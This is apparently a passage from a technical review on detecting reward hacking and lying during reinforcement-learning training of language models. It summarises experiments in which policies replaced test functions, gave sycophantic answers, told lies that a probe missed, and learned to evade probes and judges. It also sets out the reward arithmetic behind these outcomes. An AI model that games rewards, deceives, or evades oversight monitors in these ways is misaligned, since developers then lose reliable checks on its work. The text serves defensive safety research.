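The rewards in the coding environment make it possible to calculate how good a detector must be before honest work pays better than hacking. A successful hack earns 3.5, made up of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. If a detector is 90% accurate on both hacks and honest attempts, the average reward for hacking is

3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8.

The policy was solving about 35% of problems honestly when hacking took off. An honest attempt therefore earned 0.35 × 3.0 + 0.5 = 1.55 on average before penalties. With false flags on 10% of honest attempts, this becomes

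1.55 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25.

Both results match the figures that Wong and colleagues give. Writing a for accuracy and s for the share of problems that the policy can solve, the two rewards are equal when

a = 1 − s/2.

With s at 35%, a detector with random errors has to be more than 82.5% accurate for honest work to get more reward than hacking. At 70% accuracy, hacking gets 1.4 and honest work gets 0.65, so by this calculation the policy will still hack.

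This is consistent with the good result for the simulated 70% detector, which Wong and colleagues compared with real detectors. The policy also hacked in most runs with the real detectors, so the simulated one could match them without making honesty more rewarding than hacking. Its J of 0.4 was about the same as the probe's 0.41 before training (a recall of 51% minus a false positive rate of 9.6%), so the two created similar incentives at first. The judge's J was higher, at 0.64, but its accuracy fell during training, while a simulated detector's accuracy stays constant.

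The calculation can also explain why harder problems led to more hacking. If the policy could solve 20% of problems, the detector would have to be 90% accurate, whereas about 76% accuracy would be enough if the policy could solve 49%. Wong and colleagues' model initially solved 20% of the standard problems and 49% of an easier set. Among runs without a detector, switching to the easier set reduced the share that hacked from 100% to 60% and delayed the start of hacking by about 70 updates on average.

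An average solve rate can hide the problems where the incentive to hack is strongest. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, and s is zero on a problem that the policy never solves. Hacking then earns more reward than not hacking under any detector that makes even a few random errors. Removing problems that are far too hard for the policy may therefore help as much as modestly improving the detector.

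### Penalties and screening

A larger penalty lowers the accuracy that a detector needs. For a penalty P, a recall r and a false positive rate f, honest work pays better when

P (r − f) > 3 (1 − s).

With s at 35%, the right-hand side is 1.95. A penalty of 1.5 would be too small even with a perfect detector, because J = r − f cannot exceed 1. In the experiments, penalties of this size did not reduce hacking. A penalty of 6.0 lowers the required J to about 0.33, and the probe's J was above that before training.

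But a larger penalty also makes evading the detector more rewarding. When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with the policy writing useless answers, some of them empty. Almost every serious attempt received some penalty, so a useless answer that avoided it earned an above-average reward.

Screening gives the policy no direct incentive to lower the detector's score, and runs that used a probe to screen trajectories showed no representation drift. In some of these runs the policy still learned to hack, because hacks that the probe missed kept their full reward. When judges were used as detectors, screening had no advantage over penalties.

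Even screening with the true labels failed in four of ten runs. The environment counted a trajectory as a hack only if the policy had replaced the test function, passed its own version and failed to solve the problem. Training therefore still included failed attempts to hack and correct solutions that had also replaced the tests. The policy learned from these to replace the tests and eventually began to hack. A team that screens should therefore label attempts as unsafe whether or not they succeed, as METR did in MALT.

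### Results in the medical and biography environments

Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned to the two other environments. They lowered the detectors' thresholds to raise recall, replaced the hardest tasks with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and used the probes for screening instead of penalties. The table shows the change in the hacking rate compared with training without a detector.

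| Environment | Detector | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical questions | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical environment, both improved detectors brought hacking down to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The probe reduced the policy's agreement with physicians by 1.2 points, but the judge did not.

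The medical probe was not very accurate. At its improved threshold, it discarded 75% of the sycophantic answers (its recall) but also 48% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). That many false positives would be very expensive if experts had to read every flagged answer, but they were acceptable for screening because the policy could easily generate more answers.

The biography probe did worse because its recall fell from 68% on the test set to about 30% on the hacks that appeared during training. The improved judge suppressed this hacking completely, but only 32% of the claims in the biographies were true, compared with 11% without a detector and 49% after training without the loophole.

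These experiments were easier than most real training. The researchers knew each loophole and had labels for it, and they used examples from the same environments to set the improved thresholds. They also trained only one small model, with its reasoning switched off. Larger models might evade detectors in more sophisticated ways, and probes for them could be harder to train.

### Learning from fixed and fresh answers

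Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a detector only to help label a dataset, before training the policy. Their dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They used 5% of it to train a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, then simulated the labelling of the rest. The simulated experts saw only the answers that the probe flagged, and they strongly rejected any lies among them. Cheaper simulated labellers handled the other answers and usually preferred a lie to the truth.

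This gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the probe's recall is r, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r.

Lying therefore pays better than honesty only if recall is below one third, provided the policy cannot tell which lies the probe will miss.

The researchers trained policies on these labels in two ways. DPO trains the policy directly on stored pairs of answers, without generating new ones. With GRPO, the policy generated new answers, and a separate reward model trained on the same labels scored them.

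| Training method | Recall of the probe | Lies among the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

At a recall of 57%, the average reward for lying would be 0.29, below the reward of 1 for honesty. The GRPO policy still lied in 93% of its answers, because it had learned to tell lies that the probe missed. GRPO policies generally lied in more than 85% of their answers once recall fell below roughly 70% to 75%. DPO policies became less honest only gradually as recall fell, and lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic levels of recall. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, because a policy that writes many answers to each question can discover which lies earn a high reward.

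So a detector could be good enough for training on stored data but too weak for training with fresh exploration, even with the same labels. The probe was not run during GRPO training, but the reward model had learned the probe's blind spots from the labels and passed them on to the policy. A more accurate reward model made the problem worse, raising the recall needed for an honest policy from about 60% to above 75%.

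Keeping the policy close to an honest starting model also reduced lying. GRPO can include a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's answers diverge from a reference model's. When the detector's recall was about 70%, a strong KL penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. At a recall of about 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the most advanced models could use such strong penalties, which restrict what a policy can learn.

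Despite the risk of evasion, the detector makes better use of expert time than random checks. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies and experts can review 18,000 answers. If they choose answers at random, they catch 15% of the lies, and lies receive an average reward of about 1.5, more than honest answers. If they review the answers flagged by a probe with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the average reward for a lie falls to −0.4. The 18,000 reviews include those needed to find training examples for the probe.

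Cundy and Gleave also tried labelling every flagged answer as a lie without asking an expert. With equal numbers of lies and truthful answers, this would save 48,600 reviews at 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The policies were about as honest as before at recalls of 80% to 90%. Above that, lying increased again, possibly because the extra false positives revealed more about what the probe responded to. These results are preliminary, and all the experiments used one dataset with simulated labellers.

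### Effects beyond the missed trajectories

Rewarding hacks that a detector misses may also change how a model behaves in other situations. Wong and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) as evidence that models that learn to hack rewards can become misaligned more generally. They also note that this and other earlier experiments used prompts or additional training to make hacking more likely, which could affect how well the results apply to models that discover hacks on their own.

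Hacking can also pass from one model to another through training data. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, six models first learned to imitate recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to hack within 100 updates, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models trained without the recorded solutions, two learned to hack, and their performance levelled off instead of collapsing. Removing the hacked solutions from the recordings prevented the inherited hacking. A team that reuses one policy's trajectories to train another therefore has reason to relabel them with a better detector first.

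### Checking the labels again as the policy changes

An audit made before training measures the detector's performance on the original policy, and it can quickly become out of date. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Checks in between are also worthwhile, since Wong and colleagues saw evasion develop partway through their runs.

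These checks can be small if they are meant to detect a spreading exploit. If 10% of unflagged trajectories are unsafe, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. Reading 30 after every ten updates of a 400-update run would take 1,200 reviews and cost $12,000, compared with about $1 million for reading everything. If only 1% were unsafe, reviewers would have to read 300 each time to have about the same chance of finding one, which would cost $120,000 over the run.

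Such a sample gives only a rough estimate of recall. Suppose that the detector flags 400 of the 2,560 trajectories from ten updates and reviewers confirm that 360 are unsafe. If they also find three unsafe trajectories in a sample of 30 unflagged ones, the detector has missed about 216 and its recall is about 63%, though the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 90%. This estimate is a good enough reason to read more trajectories before continuing, but it is too imprecise for choosing a new threshold.

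If the errors are random, the team can use the measured rates to correct the labels. Writing z = 1 for a flagged trajectory and z = 0 for an unflagged one, the corrected label is

(z − f) / (r − f).

On average, this equals 1 for unsafe trajectories and 0 for safe ones. It becomes very noisy when r is close to f, because the denominator is small. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested corrections based on known error rates, including one that needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers. They estimated that rate during training by sending some of the rejected answers to a second model. But Gupta and Joshi found no test of these methods against errors that a policy can exploit. In a later experiment, one of the methods failed when the errors followed the model's own mistakes, so developers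 who use a correction still need to find out what the detector is missing.

A held-out detector, which has no influence on the reward, can help to reveal evasion. If the training detector flags fewer and fewer trajectories while the held-out detector continues to flag them, the policy has probably learned to evade the training detector. Agreement between the two is less informative, because evasion learned against one judge can also work on others. In three of the runs that Wong and colleagues trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A probe may therefore be a better check on a judge than another judge. The held-out detector also must not be used to choose training settings, since repeatedly picking the runs with the fewest flags would gradually select for evasion.

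The team should also keep a fixed set of known hacks and run the detector on it after each stage. Wong and colleagues describe a run in which no hacking appeared, but the probe's recall on saved examples fell from 89% to 48%. The probe had wrongly flagged about 60% of the policy's trajectories at the start of the run, so it seemed to become more accurate as the flags disappeared, even though it was losing its ability to recognise real hacks. Reading the policy's current trajectories would not have revealed the drop in recall. For a probe, the check has to use activations from the current model, because those from the original model would not show the change.

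Reviewers are most useful for behaviour that the detectors don't yet recognise. They can start with trajectories on which the detectors disagree and those from periods when the reward rises suddenly. Wong and colleagues also had a language model compare trajectories with those from a control group and list any unusual features. The model listed 80. People removed eight as trivial or unreasonable, and another model then searched the runs for the rest. Such a search can help reviewers find a new pattern, but they still have to decide whether it is unsafe and add it to the labelling rule.

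Retraining the detector on the new examples often helps, but the retrained detector needs to be tested again. In the coding environment, a probe trained on trajectories from three earlier hacking runs suppressed hacking. It showed no drift when the researchers repeated those three runs, but substantial drift in seven new ones. Gupta and Joshi report a similar limit for a judge retrained on its known weaknesses. The retraining prevented all eight earlier collapses, but another search found new inputs that the judge wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

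Occasional correct labels may not be enough to undo what the policy has learned. Gupta and Joshi report that, in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a perfect verifier on every tenth update allowed training to recover from the milder errors. Preventing collapse under the worst errors required the perfect verifier on every second update, and the policy still kept producing the feature that had triggered those errors. In a run of 102,400 trajectories, correct labels on every second update would require 51,200 expert reviews and cost $512,000. When an audit finds a spreading exploit, it is usually cheaper to pause training, repair the detector or the task, and restart from a version of the policy saved before the exploit appeared.
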